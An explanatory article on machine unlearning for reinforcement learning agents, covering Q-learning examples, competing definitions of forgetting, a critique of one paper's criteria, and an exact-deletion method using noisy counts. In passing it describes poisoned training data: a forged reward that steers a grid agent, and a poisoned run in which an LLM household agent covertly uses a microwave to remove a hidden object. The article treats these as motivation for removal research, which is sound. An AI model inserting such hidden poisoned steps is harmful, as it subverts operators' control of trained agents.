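# Unlearning learned behaviors in reinforcement learning agents

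## What reinforcement learning and machine unlearning are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more of them. Machine unlearning is the deliberate removal of something from a model after training, such as one person's records or a skill that turned out to be dangerous. Unlearning research developed around classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, and most of its definitions still assume a fixed set of independent examples. An agent often has no such set, because its experiences depend on its earlier actions, which in turn depend on what it had learned by then. This makes it harder to remove part of what the agent learned, and sometimes harder to define what should be removed.

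### A grid world with five cells

An environment consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a very small example, a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells are exits, and reaching either one ends the run. The agent can step up or down from each of the three cells in between, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Reaching the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

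The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A new agent might choose by coin flip in every state, while a well-trained one chooses "down". A single run is an episode, and the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the total reward of an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each earlier step. With γ = 0.9, a straight walk from cell 1 to the bottom exit takes three steps and has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A walk that doubles back once takes five steps and has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Discounting is the only thing in this environment that makes the longer walk worse.

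The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the cell where the agent lands, and η is the step size. Murphy's example sets η = 1 and starts every entry at 0. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps from cell 3 through the bottom exit. No reward follows an exit, so the update is 0 + 1 × (1 + 0 − 0), and Q(3, down) becomes 1. The earlier steps leave their entries at 0, because they earned no reward and every entry was still 0 at the time. In the second episode the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 3. The step gives no reward,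 but the best entry in cell 3 is now 1, so Q(2, down) becomes 0 + 1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.9. In the third episode, Q(1, down) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the same way.

The 0.9 came from the first episode, through the entry for a different cell. The agent earned no reward on the step that produced the 0.9.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between the current estimate and the updated one. The weights are shared across states, so no single number belongs to cell 2 alone. Many such agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they train repeatedly. Deleting a step from the buffer prevents its future use but doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the weights.

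### Online and offline training

In online training, the agent collects its own data. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, give the example of a driving agent that accelerates at a red light, receives a negative reward, and updates its policy. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories that someone else has already collected. The paper's example is a hospital that wants an agent to recommend treatments but cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on patients.

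The Q-learning update works on data from either source, including old logs, but an offline agent cannot explore the environment to collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the policy that collected the data never visited a state, the dataset has no information about what to do there. For example, if the log of the five-cell column comes from a policy that always stepped up from cell 1, an agent trained only on that log will never learn about the reward at the bottom.

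Unlearning is easier to think about in the offline case, because removing one trajectory from a fixed dataset leaves the others unchanged. If an online agent had never experienced its first episode, its second would probably have gone differently, since without the 1 in Q(3, down) it would have had no reason to prefer down in cell 3. The data it would have gathered instead were never recorded.

### Unlearning in a classifier

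The classical definition of machine unlearning starts from a training dataset *D* and a forget set *F*, the examples whose influence must be removed. The rest of *D* is the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set gives the retrained reference, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success entirely by comparison with it. Unlearning is exact if the procedure produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining. The definition has to compare distributions because two training runs on identical data produce different weights when their random seeds differ.

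Exact removal is rarely within reach for large models, so most work settles for approximate unlearning, which tolerates a bounded distance between the two distributions. One popular version borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a model reveals about any one record. For every set *S* of possible models it requires

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

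and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With ε and δ near zero, somebody holding the finished model can hardly tell which procedure produced it.

Retraining from scratch is exact, but it takes a lot of computation. A method called SISA reduces this by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each. A deletion request then affects only one shard, which avoids retraining the whole system, as *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes.

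The five-cell column shows what the retrained reference looks like for an agent. Suppose episodes 2, 3 and 4 all go straight down from cell 1, and someone asks to delete episode 1. For simplicity, we treat the remaining episodes as a fixed log. The table gives the values of "down" in cells 1, 2 and 3.

| After episode | Trained on all episodes | Trained without episode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
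| 2 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 4 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

If the request comes after episode 2, the trace of episode 1 is in cell 2. Resetting Q(3, down), the entry updated directly in episode 1, to 0 would be wrong because it would leave that trace in place and erase something the agent also learned from episode 2. If the request comes after episode 4, nothing needs to change because the two tables agree, and the agent should keep walking to the bottom exit.

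Under the retraining definition, unlearning removes only the extra knowledge a model gained from training on the deleted examples. Classifiers, too, can still recognize some of the examples they have unlearned, which people new to the subject tend to find odd. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognizes the deleted circles because plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

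How much a model memorizes varies widely from one example to the next. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with the memorization score, which is the probability that a model gives an example its training label when that example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair" has a high score because a model will label it "chair" only after training on that photograph. An ordinary cat photo with the right label scores close to zero.

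Membership inference attacks also exploit memorization. The attacker uses a model's behavior on a record to guess whether that record was in the training data. If the model confidently labels one particular cat a chair, the attacker can tell that it was trained on that mislabeled image. Researchers use the same attack to test unlearning. The attacker should do no better on the forget set against the unlearned model than against the retrained reference. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a cruder check in its statement of the goal, which is that performance on the forget set should be about the same as on held-out data. This check makes sense when the forget set is a random sample, but not when it is a whole class, because the retrained model has never seen that label and should score close to zero on it.

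The usual membership test for agents compares the agent under test with shadow agents, which are extra agents whose training data the tester knows. Training many shadow agents from scratch is slow, and Gong and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to checking offline unlearning. When an agent must forget a whole environment, there may be no list of records to test, because the environment's owner cannot point to the individual steps the agent recorded there, as Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reinforcement Unlearning*. Instead of comparing the agent with a retrained one, they count an environment as forgotten when the agent performs badly in it, a choice that other researchers dispute.

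### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks also undergo unintended forgetting. In catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied since McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, a network loses old skills while training on something new. A version of this happens in the five-cell column if the reward moves from the bottom exit to the top one and training continues. The next time the agent leaves by the bottom, the update sets Q(3, down) to 0, and the agent starts to lose the old route. In a network, the damage can also reach states the agent has not visited since the change, because those states share the same weights.

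Reinforcement learning is especially prone to forgetting. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the policy influences which observations come next, so the training data keep shifting even when the environment does not change. They trained a network-based Q-learning agent to balance a pole on a cart, over ten random seeds, and found that its tendency to forget rose and fell with its prediction error. They also distinguish forgetting from poor performance, since a learner can lose information without an immediate drop in its score. Scores alone may therefore be an unreliable test of unlearning.

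In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved older skills better than supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies fixed example answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They tuned dozens of models with each method, then measured older skills by testing the language model on general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. The language model's older skills stayed almost level as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

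The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's on the *new* task, measured by KL divergence. A quadratic function of that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labeling experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning seems to forget less because the agent trains on its own current outputs, so it takes small steps away from what it already does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached much the same conclusion from separate experiments. The effect is not exclusive to reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning forgot even less when Shenfeld and colleagues used correct labels chosen to keep the shift as small as possible.

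Further reinforcement learning on other tasks is unlikely to remove an old behavior by accident. A procedure that changes the policy enough to remove the behavior may also erase other skills. This loss is called over-unlearning, and it is catastrophic forgetting caused by the unlearning procedure.

### Why someone asks a policy to forget

Privacy law was the original motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, but a company may already have trained on it. Ye and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, which YouTube, Netflix and Amazon have built with reinforcement learning. Each user's history acts as a small environment to which the system adapts, and when the user opts out, the company has to remove what the system learned from that history. *Exact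 Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the unit of deletion as an episode, with one user per episode, so each deletion request applies to exactly one trajectory. It is unsettled whether approximate removal would satisfy a regulator, as Gong and colleagues concede.

Poisoned data are a second reason to unlearn, because an attacker who can edit training trajectories can steer the resulting policy. Suppose an offline log of the five-cell column contains one forged step, which records a reward of 5 for leaving cell 1 by the top exit, and no genuine run in the log ever left that way. Q(1, up) becomes 5, Q(2, up) becomes 4.5 once the log supplies a step from cell 2 to cell 1, and the agent heads for the wrong exit with nothing in the data to correct it. Once the operator has found the forgery, the retrained reference is the agent they want, and unlearning is a way to get it without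 retraining.

Sometimes the owner of an environment withdraws permission. Ye and colleagues describe a navigation agent that learns from Google Street View images and also picks up the locations of restricted areas. Here the owner objects to what the agent knows about a place, which need not involve any individual user's record. The source of a dataset can make a similar demand by claiming copyright over trajectories.

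Another reason for unlearning is that environments can become obsolete, as Ye and colleagues mention. For example, a navigation agent may have been trained before a street became one-way. This is the weakest reason for a special procedure, because ordinary further training under the new rule will overwrite the old route wherever the agent gets enough practice. Unlearning is more useful where practice is scarce or the old environment is no longer available.

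Unlearning can also target unsafe habits. In the car example, if the simulator's designers forgot to penalize running a red light, the agent may learn to accelerate through junctions because doing so saves time. The operator can show examples of the habit but cannot list all the trajectories that taught it, so removal has to generalize to junctions outside the examples. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks through long series of actions, pose the same problem. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) argues that the training signal must therefore act on a complete action sequence, and it builds its method on group-based policy optimization, which scores several attempts at a task against one another. The retrained reference is hard to define for such habits because nobody knows which data to leave out.

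## Choosing what the policy must forget and what counts as success

Unlearning requires choosing what the policy must forget and how to test that it has done so. These choices depend on each other. A hospital can compare its treatment agent with a retrained reference agent, but there is no clear reference for a driving agent that has learned to run red lights, so the test has to be based on the car's behavior.

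### From one customer's visit to a shared strategy

The smallest thing a policy may need to forget is one user's episode. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an online shop. The state is the last few items the customer chose, the action is a recommendation, and the customer either takes it or picks something else. If the customer later asks for deletion, the shop must remove that visit's influence on the recommendations it gives everyone else.

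A trajectory is the same kind of record, but it doesn't have to belong to a person. Gong and colleagues remove a set of trajectories from a fixed dataset.

*When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studies networks of robots that keep training one shared policy. An unlearning request in this setting can cover a few trajectories, everything one participant contributed, or every trajectory of one task, no matter who recorded it.

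An environment is usually a still larger unit to forget. Ye and colleagues train one agent in many environments that have the same states and actions but different transition rules and rewards. In a grid world, for example, the obstacles are in different places. Forgetting one environment means removing whatever the agent learned there, over any number of episodes.

The largest target is a strategy that any agent could carry out. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes web caches that have learned to divide their work. One cache doesn't store a file because its neighbor keeps a copy and serves it on request. If new rules forbid sharing that class of content across an administrative boundary, the caches have to give up the arrangement. Deleting the trajectories of one pair of caches would not be enough, because any other pair could do the same.

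One kind of request doesn't fit on this scale. *Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) deletes one component of the agent's observations, such as its position, from every episode at once.

### Why a policy is harder to judge than a classifier

Retraining on the remaining data may not produce the policy that would have existed without the deleted data, because a policy influences the data it later trains on. Ding and colleagues point out that some of the remaining data came from a policy that had already learned from the deleted data.

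Many policies can also earn the same return. In a three-by-three grid of cells, for example, six shortest routes connect opposite corners. An unlearned agent that takes a different route from the retrained reference may only have broken a tie differently. Disagreement between classifiers is more informative because each input usually has one right label.

An unwanted behavior can span many steps that are each harmless on their own. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* gives the example of a household agent that learns from a poisoned run of the task "put some alarmclock on the desk". In that run, the agent runs a microwave between the legitimate steps, which secretly removes a hidden object. The run still completes the task, so it earns a positive reward. Later, the agent may encounter a similar situation while carrying an egg to a desk and run the microwave again. Forbidding the microwave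 would prevent the agent from using it for ordinary cooking, so the unlearning request has to cover the sequence of steps.

Finally, an agent can often work out a good action without the deleted data. Yang and colleagues use a chain of six positions, where the agent must fetch a key at the left end and then open a door at the right end. It observes its position and whether it has the key. When its position is deleted, it can still solve the task by walking left until it has the key and then walking right. An agent that never observed its position learns the same rule, so good performance is weak evidence that a policy remembers the deleted data.

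### Three definitions of success

Under the retraining criterion, forgetting has succeeded if the policy is indistinguishable from the retrained reference. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* has the strictest version. Let *A* be the training algorithm, *U* the unlearning procedure, *z*ₜ the user in episode *t*, and *z′* a dummy user who takes the deleted user's place. Then

$$U\big(A(z_1,\dots,z_T),\,z_t,\,z'\big)\ \overset{D}{=}\ A(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1},\,z',\,z_{t+1},\dots,z_T)$$

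The middle sign means equality in distribution. The output includes the stored statistics as well as the policies, and the equality must hold for every user and every dummy. A "user" is a full list of responses to any actions the learner might take. The right-hand side therefore describes a fresh run, in which later customers react to whatever the new learner recommends. Matching a fresh run is more demanding than matching a learner retrained on old logs.

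Yang and colleagues settle for matching actions. They show the unlearned policy π′ and the retrained reference π_RT the same *n* observations, with the deleted component left out, and count how often the two agree:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi'(o_k)=\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}(o_k)\big]$$

Agreement was 100% on the chain and in a three-by-three grid. It averaged 85.76% over ten policies in a task where the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and must forget whether it has passed a waypoint. Ties between equally good moves may account for some of the 14-point shortfall, because this measure would count them as errors.

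The retraining criterion suits privacy requests and poisoned data, where the goal is to undo the effect of particular records. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) report two objections to it from research on classifiers. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching a retrained model's weights doesn't prove that the data are gone. Retraining with different settings also produces different models, so an unlearned model may fail to match one of them even if it has kept nothing from the data. Both objections are most serious when the tester has only one retrained model to compare against, which is likely when retraining takes a lot of time or compute.

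Under the performance-loss criterion, forgetting has succeeded if the policy does badly on the forget target and as well as before elsewhere. Ye and colleagues write it as two goals for the new policy π′, where π is the original policy and *S*ᵤ is the set of states in the removed environment:

$$\min_{\pi'}\ \|Q_{\pi'}(s)\|_\infty\ \text{ for } s\in S_u,\qquad \min_{\pi'}\ \|Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\|_\infty\ \text{ for } s\notin S_u$$

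The double bars stand for the largest absolute value. Taken literally, the first goal pulls the Q-values toward zero, which lowers the return only where returns are positive. If every step has a negative reward, the best policy has the values nearest to zero. The definition in words is clearer, and the experiments follow it. It defines forgetting an environment as "performing deterioratively in that environment". Ye and colleagues appeal to common sense, since people find things quickly in a place they know but not in one they have forgotten. The criterion suits revoked access, at least if the owner wants the agent to be useless in that environment from then on.

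Gong and colleagues use both criteria. They formally define success as behaving like an agent trained without the deleted trajectories, but interpret forgetting as worse performance in the states of those trajectories. These criteria can conflict even in the five-cell column from the previous section. After four episodes, the agents trained with and without episode 1 had the same table, so making the first agent perform worse in the cells episode 1 visited would make it less like the second.

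Under the non-reproduction criterion, forgetting has succeeded if the policy no longer shows a specified behavior but still completes its tasks. Wu and colleagues define the behavior by a logical formula that a program can check against a run, and set two conditions:

$$\sup_{c\in C}\ \Pr\big[\pi' \text{ shows the behavior in } c\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad J(\pi')\ \ge\ J(\pi)-\delta$$

*C* is a set of test situations that can include new layouts and hostile partners, *J* is the return on the retained tasks, and ε and δ are tolerances. The first condition concerns the worst situation because averaging could hide a habit that appears only with one unusual partner. The criterion doesn't require a retrained reference, so it suits safety requests and rule changes.

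*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* measures how often the agent exactly repeats a forbidden action sequence, and adds a similarity rating by another language model. Exact matching alone would miss an agent that looked around the room once before repeating the whole sequence. The success rate in this version includes the tasks that the forbidden sequences came from.

### Agents retrained without the environment

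Ye and colleagues had an experimental reason to avoid the retraining criterion. They trained agents with deep Q-learning in 20 environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the grid world, the agent has to reach a destination. A program placed obstacles at random, and the researchers then checked by hand for cells that were sealed off. Other tests used a simulated household, a three-dimensional maze with keys to collect, and an aircraft landing task. For the comparison with retraining, they left out one environment and trained a new agent from scratch on the others.

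Ye and colleagues report that, in all four settings they compared, the new agent performed about as well as the original in the environment left out of its training, although they plot the scores instead of listing them. They attribute this to generalization. In the other grids, the agent had learned to avoid obstacles and take a quick route to the target, and these rules worked just as well in a grid it had never entered.

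Their own unlearning methods had a much larger effect. The average number of steps in the removed environment rose from 19.34 to 55.8, and the average reward fell from −44 to −273.5. Unlearning took 18.80 seconds, compared with 198.62 seconds for retraining.

Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining is ineffective as an unlearning technique, but this seems to be the wrong lesson. The retrained agent had no data from the missing environment, so it had nothing to forget, and its skill came from environments that nobody had asked to delete. Their conference slides show an unlearned agent that says it has never seen the environment, acts at random and earns a low reward. The retrained agent had never seen the environment either, yet it did well there.

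The researchers had to keep the removed environment in the training data to get a from-scratch agent that failed there. They reversed the training signal in that environment so that the agent learned to earn less reward. This baseline performed much worse in the removed environment and stayed effective in the others, but it is hard to call it retraining without the data, since its failure depended on training with that data.

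How far the result extends depends on how similar the environments are. Ye and colleagues generated all their grids with the same random process, which makes it easy to generalize from one to another. An environment with a unique feature, such as a door that opens only after an odd sequence of moves, would resemble the star in the shapes dataset, and a retrained agent would probably do badly there. In that case the retraining and performance-loss criteria would roughly agree.

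### Three policies in one room

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose an agent has trained in 20 rooms, each a three-by-three grid of cells with the start and exit in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a run ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 1,000 steps. The owner of one room withdraws permission to use it. The original policy always crosses that room's center cell, which is now off limits.

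Consider three replacements, all of which behave like the original in the other 19 rooms:

- The retrained policy has learned elsewhere to step toward the exit, and it flips a coin when two moves are equally good. It needs 4 steps and crosses the center in half of its runs.
- The random policy chooses among the available moves with equal probability. It needs 18 steps on average and crosses the center in six runs out of seven.
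- The deliberately bad policy walks back and forth between the start and the next cell until time runs out.

The table also includes a policy that follows the wall to the exit.

| Policy | Return in the room | Runs that cross the center | Retraining criterion | Performance-loss criterion | Non-reproduction criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −4 | 50% | passes | fails | fails |
| Random | −18 | 86% | fails | passes | fails |
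| Deliberately bad | −1,000 | 0% | fails | passes | fails, because it never reaches the exit |
| Along the wall | −4 | 0% | fails | fails | passes |

No policy passes more than one test. A safety officer would want the policy that follows the wall, but it fails the retraining criterion because an observer could distinguish it from the retrained policy after a few runs. The retrained policy meets the privacy goal but can't be relied on to keep the center clear, since the route through the center is a good one that any newly trained agent might find.

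The deliberately bad policy fails the last test only because reaching this room's exit is one of the retained tasks on which Wu and colleagues measure return. If it were not, a policy that paced back and forth would pass. Whoever writes the request must therefore specify whether the agent should still be able to do its job in the place where the behavior occurred.

Random behavior is the worst choice for the center cell because it wanders for longer and so crosses the cell more often than the retrained policy does. Performance loss can also be dangerous outside toy examples. In the aircraft-landing test by Ye and colleagues, collisions tripled after unlearning. That is a success under their definition, but nobody should apply that definition to an aircraft that might still have to land there.

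### Doing worse than a newcomer

An agent that does worse than a newcomer can also reveal a deletion. A visitor who watches the deliberately bad policy in all 20 rooms will see it take 4 steps in most of them and pace up and down in one. They may not learn what is in that room, but they can guess which owner withdrew permission.

Kurmanji and colleagues raise the same problem for classifiers, where an unusually high error on a deleted example can reveal that it was deleted. They save a copy of the model at each stage of unlearning and measure the final model's error on new examples of the same kind as the deleted ones. They then go back to the copy whose error on the deleted examples is closest to the final model's error on the new ones. A similar procedure for Ye and colleagues' agents would compare the removed environment with fresh ones from the same generator. Since the agents did well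 in environments they had never seen, the procedure would probably select a copy from near the start of unlearning.

Ye and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application, and they cite Kurmanji and colleagues for this. But the cited paper undermines their definition because it sets a different standard for privacy. For removing a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error, because the model should never give the biased label again. For user privacy, they want an error only as high as a retrained model's. Ye and colleagues aim to protect the privacy of the environment's owner, yet they choose a standard much closer to the one for biases.

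They could reply that a user may want to hide having been in the data, while the owner of a building may care only about hiding its floor plan. An observer who watches a competent agent move around can reconstruct much of the plan, and Ye and colleagues worry that a retrained agent's good performance would reveal it this way. They tested this risk with an algorithm that searches for the transition rules that best explain the agent's actions. The match between the inferred environment and the real one fell from 50% before unlearning to 20% after.

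This is decent evidence that the unlearned agent reveals less of the plan, but weaker evidence of forgetting. The test measures what an agent's current behavior reveals, and part of that comes from what the agent senses on the spot. An agent that had never been in the building would also reveal the plan if it could see the walls and walk around them. Keeping a competent agent out of the building would protect the plan just as well.

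The defense also relies on randomness. An agent that always took the worst action would reveal as much as one that always took the best, because an observer could reverse its choices. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say both of their procedures add randomness to the agent's actions, so its behavior doesn't consistently point away from the reward. That may well make the floor plan harder to infer, but it doesn't hide the deletion, because an agent that acts purposefully in 19 places and erratically in the twentieth still stands out.

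The unlearned agents were also probably not very random. To represent complete forgetting, Ye and colleagues ran an agent that chose every move at random, and it needed several thousand steps to finish a task. Their unlearned agent needed 55.8 steps. It was clumsier than the original agent but evidently kept most of its ability to find the target.

In their recommendation test, each user of a film service is one environment, and the agent decides whether to recommend a film. Accuracy for the user who asked to be forgotten fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with one method and 64.41% with the other. Whether this protects the user depends on how accurate the agent would be for a stranger with similar tastes. An accuracy of 65% for the stranger would mean the agent has forgotten the user about as well as possible, but if it would be 85%, the user is getting unusually bad recommendations, which reveal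 that they asked to be forgotten.

The performance-loss criterion is therefore defensible for an owner who wants an agent to stop working in a certain place and doesn't mind if others notice, but it is a poor standard for privacy. Ye and colleagues rightly acknowledge that their measures may not capture every aspect of an agent's behavior in real applications, but the more basic problem for privacy is the definition of success.

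### A score that brings back the retrained agent

Ye and colleagues also introduce a score called forget quality, and it depends on the very comparison that their definition rejects. They call an action correct if it brings the agent closer to the target than the other available actions would, and wrong otherwise. Along a trajectory τ in the removed environment, they compute

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\ \text{average probability of a wrong action in } s}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\ \text{probability of the correct action in } s}$$

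Suppose every state on the trajectory has four actions, one of them correct. An agent that takes the correct action with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1 has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. A random agent has a ratio of 1. An agent that takes the correct action with probability 0.01 and each wrong one with probability 0.33 has a ratio of 33.

Ye and colleagues calculate the ratio after the first step, after the first two steps, and so on to the end of the trajectory, then normalize the results. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned agent's values with the reference agent's. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. They take a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting because, under the retraining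 criterion, the unlearned agent should resemble one that has never seen the environment.

Ye and colleagues report that both of their methods raised forget quality above its level before unlearning. This is hard to reconcile with their retraining result. If a retrained agent performs almost as well as the original in the missing environment, the original should already resemble it, and an unlearned agent that takes nearly three times as many steps should resemble it less. The normalization may explain the discrepancy, since it could remove differences in the size of the ratios and leave only the shape of their distributions. The choice of reference may also explain it, because they call the agents from both retraining baselines "retained models", and those from one baseline had learned to fail in the removed environment.

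A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and with a short trajectory the test may miss a large one. The test also assumes independent values, but each ratio here includes all the steps that went into the one before it. It would be sounder to train several unlearned and several retrained agents from different random seeds, run each many times in the removed environment, and decide in advance how large a difference in behavior still counts as a match.

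## Exact deletion of one user's episodes

In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Thanh Nguyen-Tang and Raman Arora prove that a reinforcement learner can meet the retraining criterion exactly, and usually without retraining, if its environment is small enough to fit in a table. Their guarantee is the strongest available. After a deletion, the learner must be indistinguishable from one that met a dummy user in the deleted user's place. The designer chooses the dummy, which can be a neutral visitor who does nothing. The dummy keeps every other episode in its numbered position, which the learner's data structure depends on.

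### Reusing the old run

Training is random, so the policy an operator has may be one that retraining could also have produced. Suppose a learner produces policy X 60% of the time and policy Y 40% of the time. If a dummy replaced one user, the split would be 55% to 45%. If the learner produced Y, the operator can keep it. If it produced X, the operator keeps it with probability 55/60 and otherwise switches to Y. The final policy is then X with probability 0.60 × 55/60 = 0.55, exactly as after retraining, but the operator switches in only 5% of cases.

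That 5% is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event *E*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)|$$

A learner is ρ-TV-stable if replacing any one user changes the distribution of its output by at most ρ in total variation distance. The rule for keeping or switching is a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions together so that the draws often agree. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) introduced this method of exact unlearning for ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

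A company can honor a deletion request by keeping the same policy, which may seem odd to the user but has a privacy advantage. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching a retrained model gives no real privacy against someone who sees the output both before and after a deletion. For example, if a published count falls from 2 to 1, the difference reveals what the deleted person contributed, even though each count was correct on its date. Keeping the old policy gives an observer no change to study, but the problem remains whenever a deletion does change the policy.

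Coupling does not help when the learner is deterministic. If the deleted user had any effect on the learner's output, the output distributions with and without that user's data do not overlap, so their distance is 1. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add noise to the data the learner uses to choose its policies.

### Noisy totals in a binary tree

The learner reduces each episode to a list of counts and rewards that records which action the agent took in each state at each step, which state followed and what reward the agent received. For the five-cell column, with a limit of ten steps per episode, the list has 700 entries, of which at most 30 are nonzero. The learner needs only the running totals of these lists.

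The noise could go on each episode separately, but the total after a million episodes would then contain a million pieces of noise. Fresh noise on each running total would avoid that, but a deletion would then change every later total. The binary tree is a compromise, which Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, had already combined with coupling for fixed datasets. It groups episodes into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each block has its own noise ξ, which the learner reuses whenever it needs that block. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, the total after 13 episodes uses three blocks:

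$$\tilde u_{13}=\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{8}x_t+\xi_a\Big)+\Big(\sum_{t=9}^{12}x_t+\xi_b\Big)+\big(x_{13}+\xi_c\big)$$

where *x*ₜ is the list for episode *t*. Even after a million episodes, a total contains at most 20 pieces of noise, and any one episode belongs to only about 20 blocks.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{B\sqrt{\log_2 T}}{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}$$

where *T* is the number of episodes and *B* is the most that one user can change a list. Nguyen-Tang and Arora set *B* to √(3*H*), where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, because a list has at most 3*H* nonzero entries. This seems slightly too small, since two users whose entries don't overlap can differ by √(6*H*), but the correction would only multiply the noise by 1.4. With their value, a million episodes and ρ = 0.05, the column needs σ of about 346 visits.

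To delete a user, the procedure starts with the block that contains only that user's episode and works up to the block that contains every episode. In each block it replaces the user's list with the dummy's, which changes the true total from *v* to *v′*. It then keeps the old noisy total *ṽ* with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{f(\tilde v;\,v',\sigma)}{f(\tilde v;\,v,\sigma)}\right\}$$

where *f* is the Gaussian density. To see how mild this test is, take a single entry whose true total falls from 1,000 to 999 and whose noisy total is 1,200. The ratio is 0.998, so the old value almost always survives.

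If every block passes, none of the noisy totals change. The policies don't change either, because the learner chose them from those totals alone. If a block fails, the procedure reflects its noisy total to the other side of the new mean, which in the example turns 1,200 into 799. It then reruns the learner from the first episode after that block.

The abstract gives the expected computation for a deletion as a fraction ρ√(ln *T*) of that for full retraining. With ρ = 0.05 and a million episodes, this is about 0.19, ignoring constants. The theorem bounds the probability of a rerun by ρ√(2 log₂ *T*), which is 0.32 for the same numbers. Its proof rounds up by a factor of two, so the true figure may well be closer to the abstract's. A rerun also takes less computation when the deleted user came recently, because fewer episodes follow.

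### Planning with noisy counts

Noise makes deletion cheap but makes the environment harder to learn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora adapt a standard algorithm called UCB-VI, which is optimistic: it overrates actions it has seldom tried, so the agent goes and tries them. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step and computes

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\ \tilde r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s')+b\Big\}$$

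Here *r̃* and *P̃* are the rewards and transition probabilities estimated from the noisy totals, and *Ṽ* is the value of the best action at the next step. The bonus *b* covers the error from limited visits and from the added noise, and shrinks as visits accumulate. An action with too few visits gets the highest possible value, *H*. The agent then takes the action with the highest *Q̃* in each state.

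The cost of learning is the regret *R(T)*, the total expected reward the agent loses over *T* episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With *S* states, *A* actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is, with high probability, at most

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}+H^3S^2A+\frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual cost of learning by trial and error, the second is a fixed start-up cost, and the third pays for the noise. No ρ-TV-stable learner can guarantee a regret below the order of

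$$H\sqrt{SAT}+\frac{HSA}{\rho}$$

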